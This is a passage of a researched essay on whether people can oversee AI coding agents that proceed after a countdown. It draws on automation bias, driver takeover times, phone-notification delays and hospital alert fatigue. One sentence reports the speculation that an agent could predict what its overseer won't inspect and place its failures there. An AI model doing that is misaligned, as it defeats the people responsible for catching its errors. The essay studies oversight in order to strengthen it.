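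Students who received the explanation of the errors followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after normal training. No kind of training reduced errors of omission. Parasuraman and Manzey may therefore be right that training does not prevent automation bias, though it can reduce how often people follow wrong instructions. The word "Verify" had no significant effect on either kind of error, which suggests that adding "please review carefully" to a notice may not help much.

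Having a partner did not help significantly either, although both students were responsible for monitoring. The partner also had arithmetic problems to solve, much as a colleague copied on an agent's notices has other work. Skitka cites earlier research on social loafing, people's tendency to make less effort in a group than alone.

Holding people accountable does not always reduce their errors. *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, found that students made fewer errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that imposing accountability on professional pilots in a simulator made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for their performance made fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin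 with.

The difference may be because pilots feel responsible whether or not a researcher tells them to, so holding them accountable could add less. If so, accountability would help most with overseers who currently have little at stake, such as a programmer whose agent can damage a database belonging to other teams. They would have to be held accountable for accuracy, because a manager who judged the programmer by the number of finished tasks would give them a reason to let the time for objecting run out.

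### Planting test items

Airports can measure how well screeners detect weapons without waiting for a real one. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine inserts a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of an ordinary bag. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* that a screener who does not respond in time gets a message that they missed a planted image. Screeners also get a message when they find the planted image or report a threat where the machine planted nothing.

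*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* gives several reasons for threat image projection. The practice makes threats more common, which should counteract the effect of their rarity. It also gives screeners feedback, which they would otherwise almost never receive, and provides the airport with a record of their performance.

The evidence that planted items improve detection is modest. Wolfe's group tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Neither making people respond more slowly nor having two people search together helped. Only short bursts of common targets with feedback, inserted among the ordinary searches, increased detection of rare targets, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with inserted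 test cases was no more sensitive than having two people screen each image.

The failure of slower responses suggests that lengthening the countdown may not be enough on its own to fix notify-and-proceed. Extra seconds help a user who needs more time to read the plan, but not one who has already decided it is fine.

Planting many errors at the start of a reviewer's shift might work better than spreading a few through the day. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several experiments in which people who began with frequent signals did better later, even after the signals became rare. This may not carry over from lights and tones to an agent's plans, but a company with paid reviewers could easily test it.

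Planted items are more clearly useful for measurement. To estimate the share of harmful actions its overseers stop, accurate to within five percentage points, a company would need about 180 planted actions if the true share were near Anthropic's 13.6%. If one in every hundred notices were planted, that would take about 18,000 notices. The planted actions would also have to resemble real failures, because a command that obviously deletes everything would make the overseers look better than they are.

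Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving people who miss test items a break, a different task or retraining. They admit that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff instead of supporting them. People may also learn to recognise the test items instead of learning to catch real errors.

Mackworth found that shorter working periods, rest and feedback all helped his participants. The EU limits airport screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a time, though *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that researchers know little about how performance changes over that time. An agent's user has no such limit and could approve commands or ignore countdowns all day.

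### Whether agents erode the skills of their overseers

Most of these experiments lasted for minutes or hours. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people get worse at catching errors over months and years, because those who hand work to an agent stop practising the skills they need to judge it. They take the idea from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

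The argument is that agents take over the tasks through which people build expertise, so experts get out of practice and beginners may never become experts. Both follow less of the work, so they understand less of what the agent is doing. They then turn to shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests, or that the agent will do what its plan says. These shortcuts usually work, which makes them hard to give up. Mitchell and colleagues add the more speculative danger that an agent could predict what its overseer won't inspect and put its failures there.

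Two studies give some support to the claim about skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI, before and after their clinics began using it to highlight possible growths. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload might explain part of the fall. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for the others, and the gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who just had it write the code.

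Neither study measured how well people check an AI's decisions, because the doctors were working without the AI and the programmers took a quiz. Someone who can no longer write a program from scratch might still recognise a command that would delete a database. Catching subtler mistakes, such as a design that will fail when many people use it at once, probably depends more on skills that need practice.

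Mitchell and colleagues argue against assuming that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, they say, while an agent takes actions and the user has to follow its plan as it unfolds. This argument applies well to notify-and-proceed, where a user who is slow to adapt loses the chance to object, but less well to work that the user can inspect afterwards at leisure.

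Mitchell and colleagues agree in part with the objection that better explanations and logs would solve the problem, but point out that an explanation can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust. To the objection that well-aligned agents will make vigilant oversight unnecessary, they answer that nobody has yet demonstrated this and that laws already require oversight. Anthropic's experiment gives a more immediate reason to doubt that people need to be so vigilant, because its classifier did far better than the testers and didn't require the agent to be trustworthy. If software checks the routine actions, people could spend their limited attention on decisions that need human judgement, though they would then get even less practice at spotting bad commands.

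To maintain skills, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do some work without AI, and that employers reward careful review instead of volume of output. Companies could test whether the practice helps by splitting new users of an agent into two groups and having one group work without it one day a week. Both groups would receive the same planted errors in their first month and again a year later. Comparing how many errors each group caught would show whether practice had preserved their ability to catch them.

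## How long it takes to notice, understand and stop

Good judgement cannot prevent an action if the objection arrives after it. Veto latency, the time from sending the notice until an objection stops the agent, has six stages:

1. The notice arrives on the user's screen.
2. The user notices it.
3. The user understands what the agent is about to do.
4. The user decides whether to object.
5. The user sends the objection.
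6. The agent halts.

Driving experiments measure how quickly a person who is ready to respond acts after an alert. Phone studies measure how long people take to look at a message. Software manuals explain what happens when a user tries to stop an agent, but they rarely give times.

### Drivers taking back control

A car that drives itself part of the time may ask the driver to take over, for example because the lane markings ahead have disappeared. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average times from 129 studies of how long drivers take to respond. The times were measured from the alert or the appearance of the hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

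Fifteen seconds may be less generous than it looks beside these driving times, because danger on the road is often obvious, while an agent's user has to read a page of text. The participants also knew they were in a driving experiment, nearly always in a simulator, and *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) warns that times in real cars can differ substantially.

Drivers who were holding a device took 1.33 seconds longer to take over on average. In a handful of studies, alerts with sound or vibration produced responses about 1.4 seconds faster than purely visual ones, so an agent that shows its plan silently in a window could get faster responses simply by adding a sound or vibration. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they had to take over, which suggests that regular users of an agent will respond faster than newcomers.

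The averages also leave out participants who did not react at all. Zhang and colleagues point out that the risk of a crash depends on the slowest responses rather than the mean, such as when a driver has fallen asleep. Such cases are rare among drivers, but an agent's user can be away from the screen for hours.

*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) examined non-urgent handovers. According to the engineering magazine Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 26 people driving at a simulated 70 mph, with and without a distracting task, needed 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take control. The University of Southampton's announcement of the results, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), advises designers to consider this range as well as the average. The slowest response would have missed a 15-second window and left about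 four seconds of a 30-second one.

People also take longer when they have more time. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers who saw a 60-second countdown took over after 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds. If the times were skewed, as human response times typically are, roughly one driver in eight took longer than 30 seconds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers in no hurry check their mirrors and adjust their seats before taking over. A longer countdown therefore gives people less spare time than its length suggests, although they may use the extra time well.

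### Why a first reaction is faster than a good decision

A driver can brake before working out whether braking is the right response. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which people with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but dangerously, by braking or steering too hard. They also cite a review of eleven studies, which found that drivers with more time took over more slowly but better. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) makes the same point about the wider literature, that a fast takeover is not necessarily safe because safety also depends on how well the driver understands the situation.

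Automation can weaken that understanding before the alert arrives. Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's advice, and then made the system fail. People with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. The amount of awareness they lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris linked the loss to a shift from actively working on the problem to passively receiving information about it. Devin's user makes a similar shift when Devin searches the code and writes the plan alone, and the user then has half a minute to catch up.

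A user who stops a sound plan because one line looks odd is like a driver who brakes too hard. A hasty objection is much safer during the countdown, when it wastes only a little time, than after work has begun, when it can cause damage. For example, the agent may have changed the structure of a database but not yet the programs that use it.

Devin's "Wait for my approval" button makes good use of this difference by letting the user react first and decide later.

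### Users who are doing something else

Noticing takes much longer when people are not waiting for an alert. Pielot, Church and de Oliveira (2014), in *An In-Situ Study of Mobile Phone Notifications*, logged 6,854 notifications on 15 people's phones over a week. The median time to view a notification ranged from 3.5 minutes for weekend messages to 27.7 minutes for weekend emails. For weekday messages, it was 6.6 minutes. The phone's screen was off when 69% of the notifications arrived.

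| Measured response | Time | 15-second window | 30-second window | 60-second window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver responding to an alert, mean across studies | 2.7 seconds | In time | In time | In time |
| Driver responding to a 60-second countdown, mean | 19.8 seconds | Too late | In time | In time |
| Slowest non-urgent driver takeover | 25.7 seconds | Too late | In time | In time |
| Phone message on a weekday, median | 6.6 minutes | Too late | Too late | Too late |
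| Email on a phone at the weekend, median | 27.7 minutes | Too late | Too late | Too late |

The sample was small, and the true delays may be shorter because some people probably read an email on a computer first or glanced at the top of the phone's screen. Someone who has just given an agent a job may also be expecting its message and notice it sooner. But the median delay for weekday messages is 13 times as long as Devin's countdown, so the true delays would have to be far shorter than measured to change the conclusion.

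*Dismissed! A Detailed Exploration of How Mobile Phone Users Handle Push Notifications* (Pielot, Vradi and Park, 2018) used a much larger sample of 278 people in Spain. It distinguished between seeing that a notification exists, checking its summary and opening the app. People opened the app for 64% of individual messages but only 16% of notifications from non-social apps such as file storage and security software. An agent's plan is usually too long for a summary, so the user has to open the app to review it.

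Those figures allow a crude estimate of the attended share. *Dismissed!* cites a large earlier study in which half of the clicks on notifications came within 30 seconds. With the same timing, users would open about 32% of an agent's notices within 30 seconds if they treated it like a friend, and 8% if they treated it like a file-storage app. Both are well below the 50% assumed in the earlier examples of expected damage.

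A louder alert may not help much on a phone. In the 2014 study, people viewed notifications as quickly with the phone on silent as with the sound on, perhaps because they check their phones often anyway. People who hear an alert may still not look at it. Chang, Chung and colleagues (2017), in *What Do Smartphone Users Do when They Sense Phone Notifications?*, studied the moments after people hear or feel an alert, when they guess where it came from and decide whether and when to look. If an agent's alert sounds like every other app's, people have little information to help them guess its source or decide whether to look.

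Users also have reasons to put off looking. Pielot and colleagues cite a study of 11 office workers who found it hard to return to a task after an interruption, and another in which people felt a higher workload when notifications arrived mid-task. Finishing a paragraph before looking is therefore sensible, but it can easily use up the whole countdown. Some researchers have proposed delaying email alerts by one to five minutes to make them less disruptive. The same delay would make Devin's notice appear after Devin had started work.

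### After the user says stop

During the countdown, stopping the agent is simple because it has not begun. Once it is working, how quickly it stops depends on what it is doing and how the user objects.

In Claude Code, typing an objection can be a slow way to stop the agent. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* explains that a message sent while the agent is working joins a queue. If the agent is running a tool, such as a command that changes files, it receives the message only when the tool finishes. If a user types "leave the database alone" while a ten-minute script is wiping it, the agent may not receive the message until the data is gone.

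A separate shortcut, Ctrl+Enter, sends queued messages right away. But if the agent is running a command that can move to the background, that command keeps running there while the agent reads the message. The Escape key is usually better in an emergency because it interrupts the agent's turn. Commands already in the background are a separate problem. When most commands exceed their time limit, Claude Code moves them to the background instead of stopping them, and in an ordinary session on the user's own computer they can then run indefinitely.

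On large jobs, the main agent often starts subagents to do part of the work. According to Anthropic, subagents in Claude Code run in the background by default, and most of them lack the tool that the main agent uses to ask the user questions. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Interactive mode* lists a separate shortcut for ending all background subagents, which the user must press twice within three seconds. Cognition's *Keyboard shortcuts*, for the command-line version of Devin, also lists one key for interrupting the agent and another for cancelling a selected subagent. A user who stops the main agent and walks away could therefore leave subagents running.

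Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature, off by default, in which several agents work as a team, and warns of known limitations in how they shut down.

GitHub documents similar complications in Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent. Pressing Escape while the agent is working only displays a reminder, and the user must press it again within half a second to cancel. Ctrl+C needs no confirmation, but it removes queued prompts first, one per press, so a user with three prompts waiting has to press it four times to stop the current operation. These rules protect users from cancelling work by accident, but they require someone in a panic to know the right keys. A user with only a phone may have no stop key, as the owner of one inbox discovered.

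Stopping an agent promptly does not undo what it has already done. When a user cancels with Ctrl+C, Copilot finishes any file write in progress, to avoid corrupting the file, and abandons the remaining changes. The user can then rewind to an earlier point, but this cannot recall a sent email or a published software release. Copilot also does not restore files over 10 MB, or any files from a turn in which it changed more than 500. GitHub's guide is inconsistent about whether a rewind preserves or reverts the user's own later edits, and a user could easily make things worse by rewinding in a hurry.

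### A thirty-second countdown, second by second

Suppose a programmer is writing an email when a notice from an agent appears in another window with a sound. The notice describes a 400-word plan. The ninth step, which wipes a shared database, ends at word 300. We assume the programmer reads 240 words a minute, which is normal for ordinary prose but probably too fast for a technical plan. The other times in this example are also assumptions.

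| Seconds after the notice | Programmer | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Is in the middle of a sentence | Shows the plan and starts the countdown |
| 8 | Finishes the sentence and looks at the notice | Waits |
| 12 | Has found the right window and starts to read | Waits |
| 30 | Has read 72 words | Starts work |
| 87 | Reaches the end of the ninth step | Has been working for 57 seconds |
| 92 | Remembers that other teams use the database | Carries on |
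| 93 | Presses the stop key | Halts, if nothing is running in the background |

The veto latency is 93 seconds, longer than a window of 15, 30 or 60 seconds. The database survives only if the agent doesn't reach the ninth step in its first 63 seconds of work. If the programmer typed an explanation instead of pressing the stop key, the message might also have to wait for a running command to finish.

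If the programmer had a button to hold the plan, they could press it at 13 seconds, having seen only that the plan is long. That would leave 2 seconds in a 15-second window, 17 in a 30-second window and 47 in a 60-second window. If the programmer took 3.5 minutes to notice, like the quickest group in the 2014 phone study, all three windows would have closed.

The order of the plan also matters. A 30-word warning about the database at the top would take less than eight seconds to read. With the same time to think and act, the programmer could object about 26 seconds after the notice, even if the timer kept running. Moving that sentence to the top would help this programmer more than doubling the countdown to 60 seconds.

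### Confirming that someone is there

Many trains have a vigilance device that requires the driver to press a pedal or button from time to time to show that they are awake. If the driver does not respond, the device sounds a warning and then applies the brakes. Under ask-and-wait, an AI agent likewise stops if the human does not respond.

An agent could ask the user to confirm they are present before it starts a countdown, and wait if nobody answers. Silence during the countdown would then at least come from someone who was at the screen a moment earlier. The developer would also learn how often users are away, which they can't tell from a log of expired timers.

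However, the check interrupts users, who could approve the plan almost as easily as press the button. Pressing it can also become a habit for programmers, as it can for train drivers, and it shows that someone is present but not that they have read anything. The check could raise the attended share but would do little to improve the detection rate.

Software could avoid the extra button by checking for signs that the user is present, such as recent typing or an unlocked screen showing the plan. This would be less annoying but more intrusive, since the agent would have to monitor the user. The agent would also pause often. In the larger study by Pielot and colleagues, phones were already unlocked for only 21% to 36% of notifications, depending on the type. An agent that counted silence as consent only when the phone was unlocked would have waited in most cases and lost much of the speed that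 makes proceeding by default attractive. The delay would most affect people who start a long job in the evening and want it done by morning.

### Delaying the effect

Some email programs hold a message for a few seconds after the user presses send, so the user can withdraw it. This works because the sender is at the screen, knows what the message contains, and often notices a mistake, such as a missing attachment, right away. An AI agent's user may have none of these advantages, so the agent would have to hold its actions for much longer.

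In the 2014 phone study, people saw most notifications within an hour, except for emails at weekends, which gives a rough idea of how long an agent might wait for an objection. The agent could finish the reversible parts of a job immediately, queue the irreversible ones, and carry them out after an hour unless the user cancelled them. The user could end the wait by approving them early, so the full delay would apply only when nobody responded.

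Claude Code can give a subagent its own copy of a project's files, so that its edits stay out of the user's main version until someone merges them. The user can then inspect finished changes, which is often easier than imagining the result of a plan. But the copy does not isolate a shared database or an email account, so the agent would still have to hold back actions that affect those.

Delays add up when one held action depends on another. If a job has three irreversible steps and each needs the result of the one before, an hour's hold on each adds three hours if the user is away. The agent could carry on as if a held action will go through, but if the user then withdraws it, someone has to undo the later work. An order that was sensible when the agent queued it might also be wrong an hour later, so the agent should check it again before placing it.

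Some actions lose their value if delayed, such as blocking an attacker who is already inside a company's network. In these cases, a developer could let the agent take a temporary, reversible step immediately, such as disconnecting one computer, but have it wait before doing anything permanent. The company can weigh the time that computer spends offline against the damage an intruder could do before anyone reads the notice.

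## Alert overload in hospitals and other workplaces

Doctors and nurses have worked for decades with software that gives more warnings than they can take seriously. Many hospitals record these warnings and how staff responded, and these records cover months or years of real work.

### Prescribing alerts

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, the software may warn that the dose is too high, the patient is allergic, or the drug interacts badly with another. The doctor can change or cancel the order, or override the alert and let the order go through. This resembles notify-and-proceed because a person receives notice of something that will happen unless they change it.

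The comparison fails in one important way, because in prescribing the human acts and the software issues the warning. A doctor who ignores an alert carries out their own decision, while a programmer who ignores Devin's notice lets it carry out a plan they may never have seen. The doctor is also at the screen when the alert appears and usually has to click to dismiss it. Prescribing records therefore can't be used to estimate how many notices people miss while away. They are better evidence of how people treat notices in front of them.

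People dismiss most alerts. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts, but only about a quarter of serious overdose warnings. More recent rates are no lower. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) counted 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals, where staff overrode 95% of them. Inpatient prescribing there produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered.

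### Whether the overrides were mistakes

Many alerts should be overridden, so a high override rate does not prove that doctors are careless. The patient may have taken the same drug combination safely for years, or the allergy record may be wrong. *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Van der Sijs, 2009), a thesis that reprints the 2006 review, describes two studies in which more than a third of the alerts were false. In one of them, reviewers agreed with 95.6% of doctors' decisions to override a valid alert. Preventable harm followed 0.8% of overrides in one study and none in another.

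A less reassuring review, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), covered 23 studies and found that the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29% to 100%, depending heavily on the type of alert. In one of those studies, by Nanji and colleagues, 92% of allergy alert overrides were appropriate, but only 12% were for alerts about patients' kidney function. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 primary-care clinicians who overrode drug-interaction alerts most often, and found 68% appropriate. Some of the others put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure.

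An appropriate override does not prove that the doctor read the alert. If most alerts are irrelevant, a doctor who dismisses every one unread will usually be right. In one survey that van der Sijs cites, 22% of general practitioners admitted to overriding drug interaction alerts without checking. Doctors at her own hospital told her they often did the same.

An AI developer could still use the method by having experts review a random sample of plans that went ahead after a countdown expired, and judge whether a careful reader would have stopped them. This would estimate how often harmful plans go ahead because nobody objects, without assuming that anyone read the notices. The sample would have to be large, because if one plan in a hundred is harmful, 496 plans would include only about five harmful ones.

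### Alarms in intensive care

Monitors in intensive care sound so often that nurses can't treat every alarm as an emergency. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded all 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients at a San Francisco medical centre over 31 days. Most only displayed a message, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

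Nurse researchers compared 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm problems with the recorded signals and found that 88.8% were false. A patient brushing their teeth can produce a signal that looks like a deadly rhythm.

Even true alarms seldom called for treatment. The monitors sounded 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal rhythm, and 502 were true. One patient accounted for 334 of the true alarms, and an implanted device ended each of those episodes. Of the other 168 episodes, only 12 lasted the 30 seconds that would warrant treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. Staff would have had to check about 320 ventricular tachycardia alarms, on average, to find one that warranted treatment.

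Drew and colleagues counted alarms rather than nurses' responses, so their data cannot show how many emergencies staff missed. They also describe a patient whose death made the news in 2010. The monitor sounded several alarms for a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

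A few causes produced much of the noise. One patient accounted for 45% of the alarms the researchers checked, because the signal was weak in most of the monitor's channels and the software did not use another channel that was strong enough. A second patient's heart beat 130 to 135 times a minute, just above the alarm limit of 130. Nobody adjusted the settings, and the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days.

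Similarly, one badly chosen rule, such as announcing every change to a temporary folder, might produce most of the notices an agent's user has to read. A developer should look for such rules before concluding that users need a longer countdown.

### Overload and learned irrelevance

People may respond to fewer alerts as the number grows because they have too many to sort through to find the ones that matter. Or they may have learned that the alerts are irrelevant and stopped examining them, even when they have time. Sending fewer alerts at once would help overloaded users, but those who have learned to ignore alerts will probably keep doing so until a larger share of them matter.

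Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied how 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York responded to about 1.27 million reminders over three and a half years. The reminders recommended care such as vaccinations and cancer screening. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient that year. The number of patients they saw made no significant difference to acceptance.

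The effect of additional reminders is consistent with overload. If it held at every level, three more reminders per visit would cut acceptance by about two-thirds. But clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, the opposite of what we would expect from overload. The study was also observational, so clinicians who received many reminders may have differed in other ways. Van der Sijs and colleagues found no link between the number of alerts and the override rate across the studies they reviewed, though they had few studies to compare. Ancker and colleagues cite better support for overload from a trial of public health messages, in which each additional message per week lowered the odds of recalling a message's content by 41%.

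Clinicians may override repeated alerts because they are overloaded or because they have already made a decision about them. Ancker and colleagues treat repeats as part of overload, because clinicians have to sort through them. But clinicians also seem to have remembered their earlier decisions. When they had overridden a reminder the first time, they overrode 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* found that clinicians were also far less likely to accept a drug-interaction alert if the patient had taken the drug before. This is often sensible, since having taken the drug without harm is evidence that the warning does not apply to that patient.

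Alerts might also lose their effect because the novelty wears off. Ancker and colleagues tested this with six new reminders, and only the one for flu vaccinations showed an early peak followed by a fall. Many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders are too few to settle the question. In an earlier study they cite, doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

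Turan assumes that fatigue depends only on how many actions a person has reviewed, which leaves out relevance and repetition. If these matter as much as the New York records suggest, an agent could preserve more of a user's attention by remembering their answer about a routine command than by spacing out its notices. The remembered answer should apply only to the same command on the same target, so that permission to delete a temporary folder does not extend to a shared one.

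### Air traffic controllers and the cry-wolf effect

Researchers looked for evidence that unreliable alerts led American air traffic controllers to miss more of the true ones, and found none. Such an effect would be expected if people learn to ignore unreliable alerts.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, studied 497 alerts at five control centres. Each warned that two aircraft were about to come too close, and 47% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore a true alert or respond to it late. They had often acted before the alert appeared.

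Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, found similar behaviour in a study for the FAA. Controllers handling aircraft between airports made no response to 62% of conflict alerts, yet none of these cases led to an operational error. When controllers did respond to a conflict, they acted before the alert 67% of the time. In many cases they had already acted or the problem had resolved itself, so the response rate alone does not show that they were negligent.

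Allendoerfer and colleagues still urged the FAA to reduce unnecessary alerts because large numbers of them could desensitise controllers. They estimated that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were unnecessary. The FAA had requested the study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly. A few hundred alerts without an error cannot rule out a rare failure.

Controllers are unusual because watching the aircraft is their job, and the alert is a backup. Devin's user is normally doing something else, and the notice may be the only sign of what Devin plans to do. The student pilots in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* were more like Devin's user, because they had a flying task to do while an alert helped them watch for other aircraft. As false alerts became more common, they complied with fewer alerts and did better at the flying task.

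The American controllers' alerts were also right about half the time, so each one was worth checking. If 1% of an agent's actions are harmful, 99% of its notices need no objection. That is closer to the West African control system described in *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), where 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months were false. Finding no cry-wolf effect when 47% of alerts were false is weak evidence that there would be none at 99%.

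### Browser warnings

Ordinary computer users do not ignore every warning either. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, collected data on 25.4 million security warnings in the Firefox and Chrome browsers. Some warned that a website would install malicious software or was a phishing site, which tricks people into revealing passwords. Others warned of a problem with the certificate a website uses to prove its identity. The browser blocked the page until the user chose to continue, so these warnings worked like ask-and-wait.

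| Warning | Continued in Firefox | Continued in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Akhawe and Felt concluded that the experience of a warning can greatly affect behaviour, because users of the two browsers responded so differently to warnings about the same problem. Firefox's certificate warning had a picture of a policeman and called the connection "untrusted". But Firefox could also remember a user's decision to trust a site, so its users saw fewer repeats. Chrome did not let users bypass certificate warnings on some important sites, which removed cases where people would probably have been careful. They estimate that this could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

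A warning's reliability probably also affects whether users heed it. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, whereas certificate warnings often appear because a harmless website is misconfigured. In both browsers, users heeded the malware and phishing warnings more often than the certificate warnings, which is consistent with learned irrelevance.

Making a warning harder to dismiss had no clear benefit. Chrome's users continued past malware warnings more often than Firefox's, even though Chrome required two clicks and Firefox only one. People seem to decide once and then click as many times as necessary. Adding an "Are you sure?" step to an AI agent's approval button might therefore help little.

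Chrome's users also dismissed the most common certificate error fastest. About half of those who continued past it did so within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for an expired certificate. They continued past 82% of warnings about the most common error and 57% of those about expired certificates. They clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings. If an agent's notice mentioned the deletion of a database only behind a similar link, hardly anyone would see it.

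### An alert that nearly blocked the order

In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a prescribing alert that stops the order instead of just warning about it. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. In Penn Medicine's account of the trial, Strom calls this one of the very few drug interactions known to matter.

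The researchers randomly divided 1,981 clinicians into two groups. For one group, a pop-up window blocked any order that would combine the drugs. The two ways around the block, according to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, were to state in the order that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular type of pneumonia or to phone the pharmacist. For the other group, the hospitals kept their usual practice, in which a pharmacist contacted the prescriber.

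The block worked much better. The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the blocked group, 57.2% of the 194 alerts succeeded, compared with 13.5% of the 148 in the other group. The university's ethics board had at first rejected the trial because the benefit seemed so obvious that denying it to half the clinicians would be unethical.

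The same board stopped the trial after six months because four patients in the blocked group had not received a drug when they needed it. The delays lasted up to three days, according to IBTimes' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, though Penn Medicine reports that none of the patients came to harm.

If clinicians in the blocked group had behaved like the others, they would have dropped about 26 orders instead of 111. The block therefore prevented roughly 85 more orders but led to four known delays. It may still have been worthwhile, depending on how many of those 85 patients would have bled, but the study measured success by what clinicians ordered rather than by what happened to patients.

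The trial shows how much D, which stood for the harm from waiting in the earlier arithmetic, can vary. Most of the blocked orders probably took a clinician an extra minute or two, while a few left patients without treatment for days, a difference that an average would hide. An AI agent that waited for approval before ordering an urgent drug could cause the same kind of delay if nobody answered. Stopping by default is therefore safest where someone can approve an exception quickly and someone else keeps track of what is waiting. The Pennsylvania board had made monitoring a condition of the trial, and without it the four delays might have gone unnoticed.

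### Reducing and ranking alerts

Sending fewer alerts would reduce the overload, but it is hard to agree on which ones to drop. Van der Sijs asked doctors and pharmacists whether their hospital could safely turn off 24 alerts that clinicians often overrode, and found little scope for doing so. When she added a level of seriousness to the text of each alert, doctors were better informed but overrode more alerts. That might be an improvement if they were dismissing the minor ones, but the override rate alone doesn't show which alerts they dismissed.

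An override rate can fall, and look like a success, even when staff respond to alerts exactly as before. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after staff removed irrelevant alerts. The removal alone could produce that drop. If pharmacists override 930 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital removes 500 of those 930, they override 430 of the remaining 500, which is 86%. Removing the 500 saves time, but a better test of attention would be whether pharmacists then accept more of the important alerts that remain.

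Ranking alerts by severity has had mixed results. At one hospital in the review by van der Sijs and colleagues, clinicians overrode 27% of serious overdose alerts and 53% of minor ones. The difference was smaller for drug interactions, where they overrode 85% of serious alerts and 93% of minor ones. In a primary-care study with three severity levels, clinicians overrode the most serious interaction alerts slightly more often than the least serious.

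Recent studies suggest that the timing of alerts matters too. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said that they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. One wanted a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back. An agent could similarly list its reversible changes in one summary at the end of the job, and interrupt only for changes that can't wait.

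Newer equipment has not solved the problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty of the studies found mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. In some hospitals, staff deliberately disabled the alarms.

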